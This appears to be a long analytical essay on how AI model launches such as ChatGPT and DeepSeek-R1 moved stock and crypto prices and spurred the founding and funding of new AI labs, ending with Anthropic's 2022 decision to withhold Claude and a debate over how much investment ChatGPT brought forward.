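*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studies 29 model releases and counts R1 twice, once at its launch and once at its "market recognition" on 27 January. The second date is a problem for an event study because the researcher picks it after seeing the price move. If nothing happened over six trading days, the chance that at least one would look significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Nvidia's fall was far too large for this to matter, but choosing the date this way could easily produce a false positive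 for a share that moved by 5%.

### Gains for users, losses for suppliers

Cheap models should help companies that use AI and hurt those that sell it. Zhao (2025) tests both predictions in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary paper on the American Finance Association's website. Zhao counted 733 of 3,474 listed American firms as exposed to generative AI because their managers or analysts had mentioned it at least once in earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. The sample excludes AI model developers and companies in the computer and chip industries.

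From 21 to 28 January, the exposed firms gained about 1.2% relative to the others, after adjusting for industry, size and other characteristics. This period extends past the crash, and the result also holds for 24 to 28 January alone. The gap did not close over the next month, which is some evidence that the gain was not just a brief burst of enthusiasm. Zhao found no effect when repeating the analysis for the days before the release or for firms that had talked about tariffs instead of AI.

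Zhao multiplies the 1.2% by the exposed firms' combined value of $16.7 trillion and gets a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because the regression weights all firms equally and Zhao finds that the effect was larger for smaller firms. Applying the average to the largest firms therefore exaggerates the total. The calculation also assumes that R1 did not affect the value of the unexposed firms.

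The results for smaller firms are still useful because these are the listed companies most like startups. The gains were larger for young firms and for firms that had trouble raising money, which fits the idea that R1 made AI affordable for them. They were also larger for firms that data leaks would hurt most, such as those that spend heavily on research. A company can run R1 on its own computers without sending its data to OpenAI.

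The companies Zhao left out of the main sample lost 4.6% on average over the same six days. They include Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and many computer and electronics manufacturers. In Taboga's figures for 27 January, an index of semiconductor companies fell 9.1% and Alphabet fell 4.2%, but Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%. Hansen and Alpert (2025) reported in *AI Stock Rout* that utility shares also fell. Investors had expected data centres to buy a great deal of electricity.

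Taboga's figures are price changes that are not adjusted for the overall market, and he does not claim that R1 caused them. But they fit his explanation that investors treated R1 as news about how many chips AI would need. If so, the investors who sold have been wrong so far, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Cheaper models may have led people to use AI so much more that demand for chips rose. Nobody can check whether demand would have grown even faster without R1.

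### Chinese shares

Li's study covers 152 Chinese companies that the data provider Wind lists as AI shares. It concludes that R1 raised their value, but that result depends on the time window and on whether the market index is the CSI 300, which tracks large Chinese companies, or the CSI 1000, which tracks smaller ones.

| Trading days around 20 January | CAR, CSI 300 | CAR, CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|
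| −1 to +1 | −1.8% | −2.1% |
| −5 to +5 | −0.1% | −3.0% |
| −10 to +10 | +4.6% | −3.2% |
| 0 to +10 | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| 0 to +20 | +3.6% | −4.2% |

Li says that changing the index doesn't change the direction of the results, but two of these five rows change sign. If smaller companies in general did well in early 2025, measuring small AI companies against the CSI 300 would attribute that rise to R1. Investors in Chinese markets also had only one trading day, 27 January, between the peak of attention and the Lunar New Year closure from 28 January to 4 February.

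The reported test statistics are also too large. Li gives the sample size for days 0 to +10 as 1,672, which is 152 companies times 11 days, so the test treats each company as 11 separate observations. Counting each company once reduces the test statistic from 15.2 to about 4.6 with the CSI 300, and from 3.0 to 0.9 with the CSI 1000. Even these figures assume that the 152 companies moved independently.

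Surprisingly, Chinese suppliers of computing power gained 15.1% over days 0 to +10, while application companies gained 4.9%. In the United States, the suppliers lost value. Investors may have expected Chinese developers, cut off from the best American chips by export controls, to buy more domestic hardware. But the average gain of 5.9% across all 152 companies is hard to reconcile with the Chinese figures, because the 15 companies that work in both fields would have had to lose about 11% on average even though both fields rose.

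Zhao offers better evidence for China by comparing firms that had mentioned generative AI in their 2023 annual reports with firms that had not. The exposed firms gained even more than in the United States. Zhao also posted a question about DeepSeek to 925 Chinese companies on official investor websites, mostly in March 2025. About 23% said they already used it and 32% said they planned to. The plans deserve less weight than the reported use, because a board secretary answering a shareholder in public has an incentive to sound up to date.

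### Crypto tokens as a measure of attention

Shares in AI companies can rise because investors expect higher profits or because AI is in the news. The second effect is easier to see in crypto tokens, since many carry an AI label but have no connection to OpenAI. Saggu and Ante (2023) studied 16 such tokens from October 2022 to January 2023 in *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (*Finance Research Letters*). One belongs to a marketplace for AI services and another to a hedge fund that trades on AI predictions.

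Saggu and Ante compared these AI tokens with tokens unrelated to AI. Their tests for parallel trends gave mixed results, so they used synthetic difference-in-differences, a variant of the usual method. It gives more weight to the comparison tokens whose earlier movements most resemble those of the AI tokens, and to the earlier days that most resemble the period after the launch. They used the weighted comparison group to estimate how the AI tokens would have moved without ChatGPT.

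The AI tokens gained between 10.7% and 15.6% more than the comparison group in the month after ChatGPT's launch, and between 35.5% and 41.3% more over two months. The one-month estimate is imprecise. In the basic version it is 11.2% with a standard error of 6.7%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2% to 24%. The 15.6% estimate compares the AI tokens with a single index, so the new method has no other tokens to weight and gives the same result as ordinary difference-in-differences. In a broader set of 86 tokens, the effect was about half as large or less.

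The two-month result is much clearer statistically, but other events had more time to affect it. The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, in the middle of the period used to set the weights, and cryptocurrencies rallied in January. The main comparison group consists of the 15 largest tokens, such as Bitcoin, and small tokens often rise faster than large ones in a rally. Saggu and Ante also compared the AI tokens with indices that exclude the largest cryptocurrencies, and the effect did not shrink, which partly addresses the concern about token size.

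Saggu and Ante then tested whether token prices followed public attention. After the launch, the AI tokens rose on days when more people searched Google for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The other large tokens did not, and neither did the AI tokens before the launch. Financial news, which they use as a measure of professional investors' attention, had a much weaker link to prices. They conclude that the public did most of the buying. The size of the link between searches and prices is uncertain, because rising prices can also lead people to search.

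Even so, this is the best evidence that a launch can raise the price of something merely because it is labelled "AI". Venture investors spend weeks examining a company and may be less easily swayed. But in 2023 Aakrit Prasad found that investors would not meet founders without generative AI in their products, which suggests that the label mattered to some of them too.

### From share prices to private companies

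Startups have no daily share price, only the valuations that investors set in funding rounds. Share prices therefore show what investors expected of listed companies, which are mostly older and larger than those a launch might lead people to found. A fall in Nvidia's shares could mean that investors expected more model developers, because training had become cheaper, or that they expected every developer to need less money. We can't tell from the fall whether anyone then founded a company.

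The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that prompted the United States to spend heavily on its space programme. According to Taboga, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. Lindy's switch is an example of the cheaper-tools channel, and it helped an existing application company at the expense of a model developer.

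Reflection AI is the clearest example of a company raising money in response to DeepSeek. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in 2024, and it first worked on AI agents that write code. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion to build open models in the United States. Laskin called DeepSeek's models and Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, a wake-up call, and warned that other countries would otherwise set the global standard. The investors included Nvidia, whose market value had fallen by $600 billion in one day nine months earlier because of R1.

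Reflection already existed when R1 was released, but R1 gave it a different product to build and an argument for funding it. It is unclear how much of the $2 billion depended on that argument, because a founder raising money for open models will naturally mention the most famous one, and investors were also backing former DeepMind researchers with other plans. A fair test would compare Reflection with a similar team that raised money at the same time for closed models.

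Reflection raised about 360 times DeepSeek's $5.576 million, which also contradicts the idea that after R1 anyone could build a leading model for a few million dollars. DeepSeek's figure covered the computing for training the base model but left out earlier research and failed experiments, and some analysts doubt it anyway. Investors seem to have concluded from R1 that there was room for another developer of open models, but not that it would be cheap.

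Chinese developers raised money after R1 as well. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two fairly young model developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Researchers could therefore see how the launch of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 affected its closest competitors. Between 15 and 17 July, Zhipu fell 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost about 1% each. Nvidia fell 4.6%. K3 was priced close to the leading American models, so it gave investors less reason than R1 to expect a fall in spending on chips, but it showed that one more company could compete at that level.

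Taboga warns that this window also included company earnings reports, a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. None of these seems likely to have cut Zhipu's value by a third while barely affecting Alibaba's. The launch may have hurt existing independent developers much more than the technology giants, as ChatGPT had hurt Jasper.

Even OpenAI and Anthropic now have something close to a daily price, because cryptocurrency exchanges list futures on their expected share listings. Over those two days, the OpenAI contract fell 5.0% and the Anthropic contract 1.8%. Few people trade these contracts, so their prices are unreliable, and the contracts exist only for companies that are already famous. Moonshot benefited from the launch. Within days it was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual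 recurring revenue of $300 million.

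## Model developers founded since ChatGPT

There are too few new model developers to run a regression. Each one can instead be studied individually, by comparing its founding date with what the founders said, what they did before, and who funded them. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a comparison group, because founders usually explain their motives afterwards, and often to people they want money from. But it can rule out some explanations. For example, if a founder bought computers for the company in 2021, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot have prompted the idea.

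The table counts months from November 2022 and includes Anthropic and Character.AI for comparison. A dash means the figure is undisclosed or uncertain.

| Company | Founded | Months after ChatGPT | Founders came from | First large round | Valuation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | before | OpenAI | $124 million, 2021 | $965 billion, mid-2026 | Yes |
| Character.AI | 2021 | before | Google | $150 million, March 2023 | $1 billion, March 2023 | Yes |
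| xAI | March 2023 | 4 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI and others, with Elon Musk | $6 billion, May 2024 | $250 billion, February 2026 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023 | 4 | Recurrent AI | over $1 billion, February 2024 | about $30 billion, planned listing, July 2026 | Yes |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | 5 | Google DeepMind, Meta | €105 million, June 2023 | €11.7 billion, September 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | 8 | High-Flyer | High-Flyer's own money | — | Yes |
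| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | 19 | OpenAI and others | $1 billion, 2024 | $32 billion, 2025 | No |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | 27 | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion, July 2025 | Yes |
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | 34 (at launch) | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million, September 2025 | — | Not at launch |
| Humans& | 2025 | 26–37 | Anthropic, xAI, Google | $480 million, January 2026 | $4.48 billion, January 2026 | Not in early 2026 |
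| Flapping Airplanes | late 2025 | about 36 | Stanford | $180 million, January 2026 | $6 billion, October 2026 | No |
| Mirendil | about the start of 2026 | 37 or more | Anthropic | $200 million, June 2026 | — | — |
| Noeri | 2026 | 38–48 | Stanford | $110 million, November 2026 | — | Yes, for companies |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | 45 | Google | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | — | No |

### Four companies founded in 2023

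Elon Musk was the most open about his motive. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and in December 2022 he began complaining that the company was training its AI to be "woke". He registered xAI in March 2023 and told Fox News a month later that he would build a truth-seeking rival, "TruthGPT". ChatGPT was therefore at least his target, but his quarrel with OpenAI predated it, and he could afford to start a laboratory without first impressing investors. xAI did not raise large outside funding until its $6 billion round, which closed 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. By then the company had its own chatbot, Grok.

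Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in Beijing, told Tencent News in 2024 that his first funding round came together in February 2023. January would have been too early, he said, because investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT, and April would have been too late. If he is right, the launch opened a fundraising window of about a month. A year after that first round, Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion in Moonshot, reportedly paying partly in cloud computing credits.

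Mistral's three founders left Google DeepMind and Meta in the spring of 2023. They told investors that most of the profit from generative AI would go to whoever made the models, that a few American companies were about to control them, and that Europe needed its own. Lightspeed, an American venture firm, led the seed round. ChatGPT had just revealed the market the pitch depended on, so the pitch would have been harder to sell a year earlier. However, the founders already built language models for a living and might have left even without ChatGPT.

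Liang Wenfeng was interested in AI research before ChatGPT, although he founded DeepSeek after its release. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, began to build a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had already made the direction of the field clear. He announced DeepSeek in April 2023 and set up the company in July. ChatGPT may have affected that timing, but a study that counted DeepSeek as a response to ChatGPT because of its founding date would overstate the influence.

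High-Flyer funded DeepSeek because outside funding seemed unlikely. Liang said in the same interview that the venture firms he had approached were wary of funding research because they would need to sell their stakes and wanted products soon. Two years later, venture firms were competing to fund laboratories that had no product.

### Companies that were already there

Seven researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised $124 million that year and $580 million in April 2022, when it had nothing on sale. Most of the second round came from the crypto exchange FTX, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary venture firm would have paid. In 2023 Google invested $300 million, and Amazon later promised up to $4 billion. Together, these amounts were about six times what Anthropic had raised before ChatGPT, though by then investors could also judge a public version of Claude.

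Character.AI makes a cleaner comparison. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built, and they opened their own to the public in September 2022. Six months later, Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round at a valuation of $1 billion, although the company had almost no revenue. The founders and the basic product were the same as before ChatGPT, and the company's earlier funding had come to about $43 million. (It had also gained a lot of users in those months, some of whom presumably came because ChatGPT had made chatbots famous.)

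In both cases the researchers left before the launch, which suggests that ChatGPT affected how much money they raised more than their decision to leave. S&P Global (2026) revisited the leading generative AI startups of two years earlier and found that even among the ten best funded, three had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a buyer or become hollow shells. Anthropic, by contrast, had closed 15 funding rounds in four years.

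### The neolabs

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. It raised $1 billion within four months, and less than a year after that investors valued it at $32 billion. SSI entered a field that had looked settled by early 2024. Each large cloud company had chosen a model developer to back, and training seemed too expensive for a startup, according to Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab*.

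The press calls companies like this neolabs. They put research ahead of revenue, and their founders usually come from a large AI company or a leading university. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports that The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% (at most ten companies) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

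Other counts are quite different. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in funding, while Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists only 12 companies, with about $30 billion raised between them. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, accounts for more than half of Etzioni's total, at $16.2 billion. The Economist's figure cannot include both Prometheus and SSI, which raised $8 billion, because together they exceed $23 billion. Any total for neolabs therefore depends on whether one or two very large companies are counted.

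The timing is more informative than the totals. Radical Ventures puts venture funding for model developers outside the largest laboratories at under $1 billion a quarter until early 2024, with a steep rise from SSI onwards. It also estimates that neolabs raised about seven times in one year what OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised before ChatGPT. That comparison implies:

7 × $5.3 billion ≈ $37 billion

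So roughly nine tenths of the $40 billion arrived in the most recent year, more than two years after the launch.

Radical Ventures has an interest in making the wave look large, because it invests in neolabs and co-led Discovery Loop's round. Its series must also omit some companies, because Inflection AI, a chatbot developer founded in 2022, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 alone, which would have exceeded the $1 billion ceiling. Funding in the period after ChatGPT was probably higher than the series suggests, at least for well-connected founders. But the rise since 2024 is too steep for one missing round to explain.

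The companies have less in common than the name implies. Periodic Labs and Mirendil want to automate scientific research. Humans& is building systems that remember past interactions and help people work together. Flapping Airplanes is looking for ways to train models on much less data. According to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026), Noeri adjusts the instructions, tools and models a company uses for each task, and a person approves every change.

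Discovery Loop is the startup of Jeff Dean, who joined Google in 1999 and became its chief scientist, and three other Google veterans. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that it has 43 employees. The company aims to have AI run the whole research cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, and plans to be its own first customer. Dean claims that each employee is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that he published no data supporting this.

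### Why investors pay for a laboratory without a product

Etzioni argues that investors in neolabs are paying for the chance of a second OpenAI. OpenAI spent seven years mainly on research, then released ChatGPT and went from almost no revenue to more than $10 billion a year within three years. An investor who waited for a popular product would have missed the cheapest shares. OpenAI had sold access to its models since 2020, so its move from research to revenue was slightly less abrupt than this suggests, but the earlier revenue was tiny compared with what followed.

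Investors have to judge a new model developer that has no product by its people, and few people have trained a leading model. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article that Mint carried in January 2026, that the heads of the largest technology companies were offering AI experts more than $300 million each. Compared with those offers, a seed round of $100 million or $200 million can look like a reasonable price for a whole team. The Israeli newspaper Globes describes such a round as a way to "lock in" about 15 leading researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta can hire them.

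New AI developers can lose their founders to larger companies. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026. Meta has hired five of the startup's founding members in all, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026), and reportedly began recruiting them after Murati turned down an offer to buy the company.

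Yet its valuation kept rising. According to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), in November 2026 the company was close to raising $5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $40 billion, more than three times its valuation in July 2025. If investors had been paying only for the original team, the departures should have lowered the valuation, but by then the company also had products. It sells Tinker, a tool for adapting models, and in July 2026 it released a model called Inkling. Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones* puts its annual revenue at over $100 million, so investors would be paying up to 400 times revenue.

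As with other startups, investors expect most of these laboratories to fail, so the winner has to be very large. Etzioni multiplies the combined value of his 12 companies, $127 billion, by the tenfold return that early investors aim for, and concludes that a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion. This is correct for an investor who owns the same percentage of every company. An investor who puts the same number of dollars into each needs the winner to grow 120-fold, to $420 billion if it is AMI Labs or $3.8 trillion if it is SSI.

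It is more useful to calculate how likely success has to be. Suppose a laboratory valued at $5 billion will either reach $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in mid-2026, or become worthless, and that later rounds halve the early investors' share.

Break-even chance = $5 billion ÷ ($965 billion × 0.5) ≈ 1%

An investor who wants to earn 20% a year for seven years needs 3.6 times as much, which requires a chance of about 4%. By the same calculation, SSI, at $32 billion, needs a chance of about 24%. The chances for Etzioni's 12 companies add up to 0.94, so their prices make sense if investors expect roughly one of them to become another Anthropic, which is optimistic but not absurd. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital thinks the vast majority will produce something only slightly better than existing models, and told the Journal that "if you're incrementally better than alternatives, you don't matter".

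Even if a developer fails, its investors may not lose everything, because a large company may pay for the team. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024 and licensed its technology. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August and reportedly bought out its investors at two and a half times the company's March 2023 valuation. Venture firms count on such exits. NEA's *The AI Neolab Wild West* argues that established companies pay high prices for specific AI capabilities they cannot build fast enough themselves. Radical Ventures calls such a sale its base case, but warns that most of the likely buyers have already chosen a partner.

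Chip suppliers have a further reason to invest. Nvidia owns shares in nine of Etzioni's 12 companies, and neolabs typically spend well over half their money on computing, so some of Nvidia's investment returns to it as sales. If Nvidia invests $5 billion in a laboratory that spends $3 billion of it on Nvidia systems, and 70% of the price is gross profit, Nvidia earns back $2.1 billion. The shares effectively cost it $2.9 billion. Nvidia can therefore pay a price that a venture firm would refuse. The saving disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to another customer, which has been true for much of the boom.

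These investments have become very large. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI, according to a source cited in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). That is more than the $3 billion SSI had raised from everyone else. SSI said the money would increase its computing power tenfold within a year, and that its research had become "worth scaling". Nvidia had some evidence for this, because SSI had shown Nvidia research that it otherwise keeps secret, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. In September Nvidia was also in talks to provide about half of Thinking Machines' funding round, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*.

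Etzioni compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also spend years without revenue and mostly fail. Biotechnology investors usually pay in instalments that each depend on a scientific result, whereas a neolab often gets its money in one large round. This gives researchers freedom, but it leaves investors unable to withhold money if the experiments go badly.

### Disputes, doubts and plentiful money

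Factors other than ChatGPT may also explain why the neolabs were founded. Founders may have left after disputes with their employers, or because they believed current methods had reached their limit. Investors may also have had more money than they could place elsewhere.

Disputes explain some departures. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 and left six months after Altman's return. Murati ran the company for three days during that crisis. She now argues that an AI company's governance "should not hinge on one person" and gives this as one reason for her laboratory's more open approach. Discovery Loop appeared on the day Alphabet reorganised its AI division and several leaders of its Gemini models left. But a dispute at a large AI company cannot explain Flapping Airplanes, whose founders were mostly students, or Noeri, whose founders are Stanford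 professors.

Disagreements at OpenAI don't explain why SSI raised so much money. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI after disagreements, and they raised $124 million in their first year. SSI raised eight times as much in four months. Sutskever's greater fame accounts for part of the difference, but between the two departures OpenAI had also shown what such a company could become. ChatGPT's launch may also have contributed to the dispute that preceded Sutskever's departure. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

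Many neolab founders believe that present methods have reached a limit, though the large developers disagree. Etzioni finds some version of this belief at all 12 companies he examines. Sutskever said in November 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years of scaling up, although his company, SSI, first used Nvidia's money to buy much more computing power. Founders also have a reason to say that present methods have reached a limit whether or not it is true, because a startup with a hundredth of OpenAI's computing power has to persuade investors that computing power won't decide which companies succeed.

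This belief is also too old to explain the timing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published his case for a different approach in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. He didn't leave Meta until late 2025, and his company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The main change in between was how much investors would pay for the idea. Some of the newest neolabs also assume the opposite. Discovery Loop uses AI agents to improve its own models, which makes sense only if today's models are already good enough to help.

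Plentiful funding fits the timing best. American AI startups raised a record $222 billion in 2025, and some researchers founded companies because they feared the money would run out. Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised $50 million that November for Inception, which generates text and code with a method better known for generating images. "It's now or never," he told the Journal. His remark is unusually direct evidence that plentiful funding brought the founding of companies forward, since he might otherwise have started the same company a few years later or stayed at Stanford.

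But investors also had plenty of money in 2021, and very little of it went to laboratories without products. Money became available to them only after ChatGPT had shown how quickly research could produce revenue. The neolabs therefore seem to be a delayed response to proven demand, while the companies of 2023 responded to the initial attention. Plentiful money is part of this explanation more than an alternative to it. By 2025, however, ChatGPT's launch was only part of the proof, because Claude's sales, better models and several years of rising valuations had added to it.

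### Foundings with evidence and foundings with only a date

Evidence other than founding dates links only a few of these companies to a product launch. For xAI, the evidence is the founder's motive, and for Moonshot, it is the month in which investors were willing to fund the company. Mistral's pitch is consistent with a response to ChatGPT but does not prove it was one. DeepSeek's chips suggest that it was not responding to a launch. Among the later companies, Reflection AI has the strongest evidence of a link because it turned to open models after DeepSeek-R1, though it already existed by then.

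Yejin Choi told Bloomberg that the idea for her company, Noeri, came partly from working with Stanford biologists who wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models. This connects Noeri to OpenAI's prices, but not to a particular launch. SSI and Thinking Machines are connected to OpenAI through former employees. The founders of Periodic Labs, Humans&, Flapping Airplanes and Mirendil talk about research in their public statements, and the only link between these four companies and ChatGPT is that they were founded after its release.

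Because there are so many launches, dates alone can easily mislead about which one, if any, prompted a company's founding. Murati left OpenAI in autumn 2024 and announced Thinking Machines in February 2025. The announcement came three weeks after DeepSeek-R1 caused the fall in Nvidia's shares, so a careless study could credit R1 with the company's founding. The product news closest to Discovery Loop's founding was a delay rather than a launch. Google had planned to release the main version of its latest Gemini model in June and had still not done so.

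Employment records would allow a better test of whether ChatGPT mainly led more researchers to start companies or mainly increased the funding they could raise. A researcher could list everyone who had published on large language models by 2021, then count how many left each quarter to found a company and how much they raised. Departures should jump in 2023 under the first explanation, but continue at about the old rate while first funding rounds grow under the second. DeepMind would be a good place to start, because more than 40 neolab founders have come from there, more than from the other three leading laboratories combined. The cases above fit the second explanation better, but they include only companies that raised money, so they would omit a researcher who left Google in 2021 with the same plan and failed to raise any.

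## The Claude release that Anthropic withheld in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile from 2024, the company finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, knew that a release could make the company rich and famous, but he decided against it, and his staff kept testing the model internally. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later.

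Amodei told TIME that he had wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He gave the same reason in a February 2026 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), where he described "a one-time overhang" in which Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how capable the models had become, while almost nobody else could. Once ChatGPT had shown everyone how capable the models were, the race had begun and Anthropic had no more reason to wait. NDTV reports that it released Claude in March 2023.

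Amodei thinks that withholding Claude probably gained the world a few months, and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. He gave this account in 2026 after his interviewer said that people distrust companies that claim to do good, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large and useful. He had been less sure in 2024, when he told TIME that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo's estimate that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars is hard to check, since nobody knows how many people would have used Claude.

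### How long the delay could have been

Anthropic held Claude back for about half a year or more, but this could have delayed a race only for the three months or so before ChatGPT's release. Even three months is probably an overestimate, because a company of 50 people would have needed time to turn the model into a product and find enough computers to serve the public.

Releasing Claude might not have started a race. Character.AI's chatbot had been public since September without setting off anything like the rush that followed ChatGPT. If Claude had a one-in-three chance of setting off the same rush three months early, withholding it delayed the rush by one month on average. The one-in-three figure is invented, but crediting Anthropic with a full three-month delay assumes that a release was certain to start a race.

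There is also an unconfirmed claim that Claude hastened ChatGPT. A participant in an online discussion said that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do, and guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. OpenAI abruptly changed its mind about the chatbot in November 2022, but the Forbes account gives other reasons for that decision.

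If the claim is true, Anthropic's restraint gained less time than Amodei thinks. That would not mean Anthropic should have released Claude, because OpenAI would have learned much more from a public launch than it did from a rumour.

### The $10 billion estimate

The value of delaying a launch depends on how much investment the launch adds. Paul Christiano and one of his critics argued about this in January 2023, when Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in an online post. He had helped develop RLHF, the ranking method that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, as safety research.

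The critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The critic estimated that together these led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, beyond any that GPT-3 had already caused. The critic also doubted that anyone else would soon have done the same, because GPT-3 had been available for a long time without anyone turning it into a ChatGPT, and the only other developer known to train models this way was Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

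Christiano thought RLHF had mattered much less. Comparisons of OpenAI's models with and without it showed only modest gains, and he expected that training a model on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to reach, and released it when most people did not realise how good the models had become. He thought they would have realised this sooner or later anyway, probably when GPT-4 was released. He accepted that someone could reasonably call the launch destructive, but he would not treat the $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have been invested. He proposed asking how much investment the launch had brought forward, and by how long.

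He also thought the critic was handing out more credit than there was. AI investment in 2023 depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the transformer and much else, and these causes could not all have effects as large as the critic claimed for ChatGPT. The critic answered with a calculation:

Total AI investment in 2023: $200–500 billion

Variation between years, at 50%: $100–250 billion

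Half of that variation depends on products: $50–125 billion

ChatGPT's share, if it added $10 billion: 8–20%

A share of 8–20% is not outlandish for the most successful AI product to date. But the critic guessed every input, and another participant thought the total was far too high because the big technology companies could hardly have hired people fast enough to spend that much.

Christiano's objection about credit is weaker than it sounds. Independent causes partly cancel out, because some raise investment while others lower it. If 100 of them each move investment by $10 billion in one direction or the other, the typical size of the total movement is

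√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

and not $1,000 billion. Many things could therefore each have had a $10 billion effect.

Once Christiano saw how broadly the critic was counting, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, only 2–5% of the total. But he guessed that without the launch, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) would arrive one to four weeks later, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks because they expected much of the new money to go directly toward building it. The critic worried even more about the number of companies taking part, and considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the AI developers already ahead.

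The main disagreement was over how long the gap would have lasted without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. Google might have closed the gap earlier. In Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says Google nearly launched a similar product, but that internal sceptics, fears for its search business and safety concerns stopped it.

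At least three companies had such a system, so one of them would probably have launched it before long. But a company can have a chatbot and not release it, as Google did. GPT-4 might not have drawn public attention either if OpenAI had only sold developers access to it, as it had with GPT-3.5. Still, OpenAI was looking for a popular product and had a better model nearly ready, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

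### Money brought forward

Christiano's question about timing leads to a simple calculation. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose investors spend at a rate of $5 billion a year on the day of a launch, and that this rate would double every year even without the launch. After t years the rate is 5 × 2ᵗ, and adding it up over the first year gives

5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ $7.2 billion

Now suppose the launch brings the whole path forward by four months. At every moment, investors spend at the rate they would otherwise have reached four months later, which is 2^(4/12) ≈ 1.26 times as high. The extra spending in the first year is

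$7.2 billion × (1.26 − 1) ≈ $1.9 billion

The table repeats this for other shifts, and for later years if the path without the launch never catches up.

| Investment moves forward by | Extra in year 1 | Extra in year 2 | Extra in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 4 months | $1.9 billion | $3.7 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 6 months | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
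| 12 months | $7.2 billion | $14.4 billion | $28.9 billion |
| 15 months | $9.9 billion | $19.9 billion | $39.8 billion |

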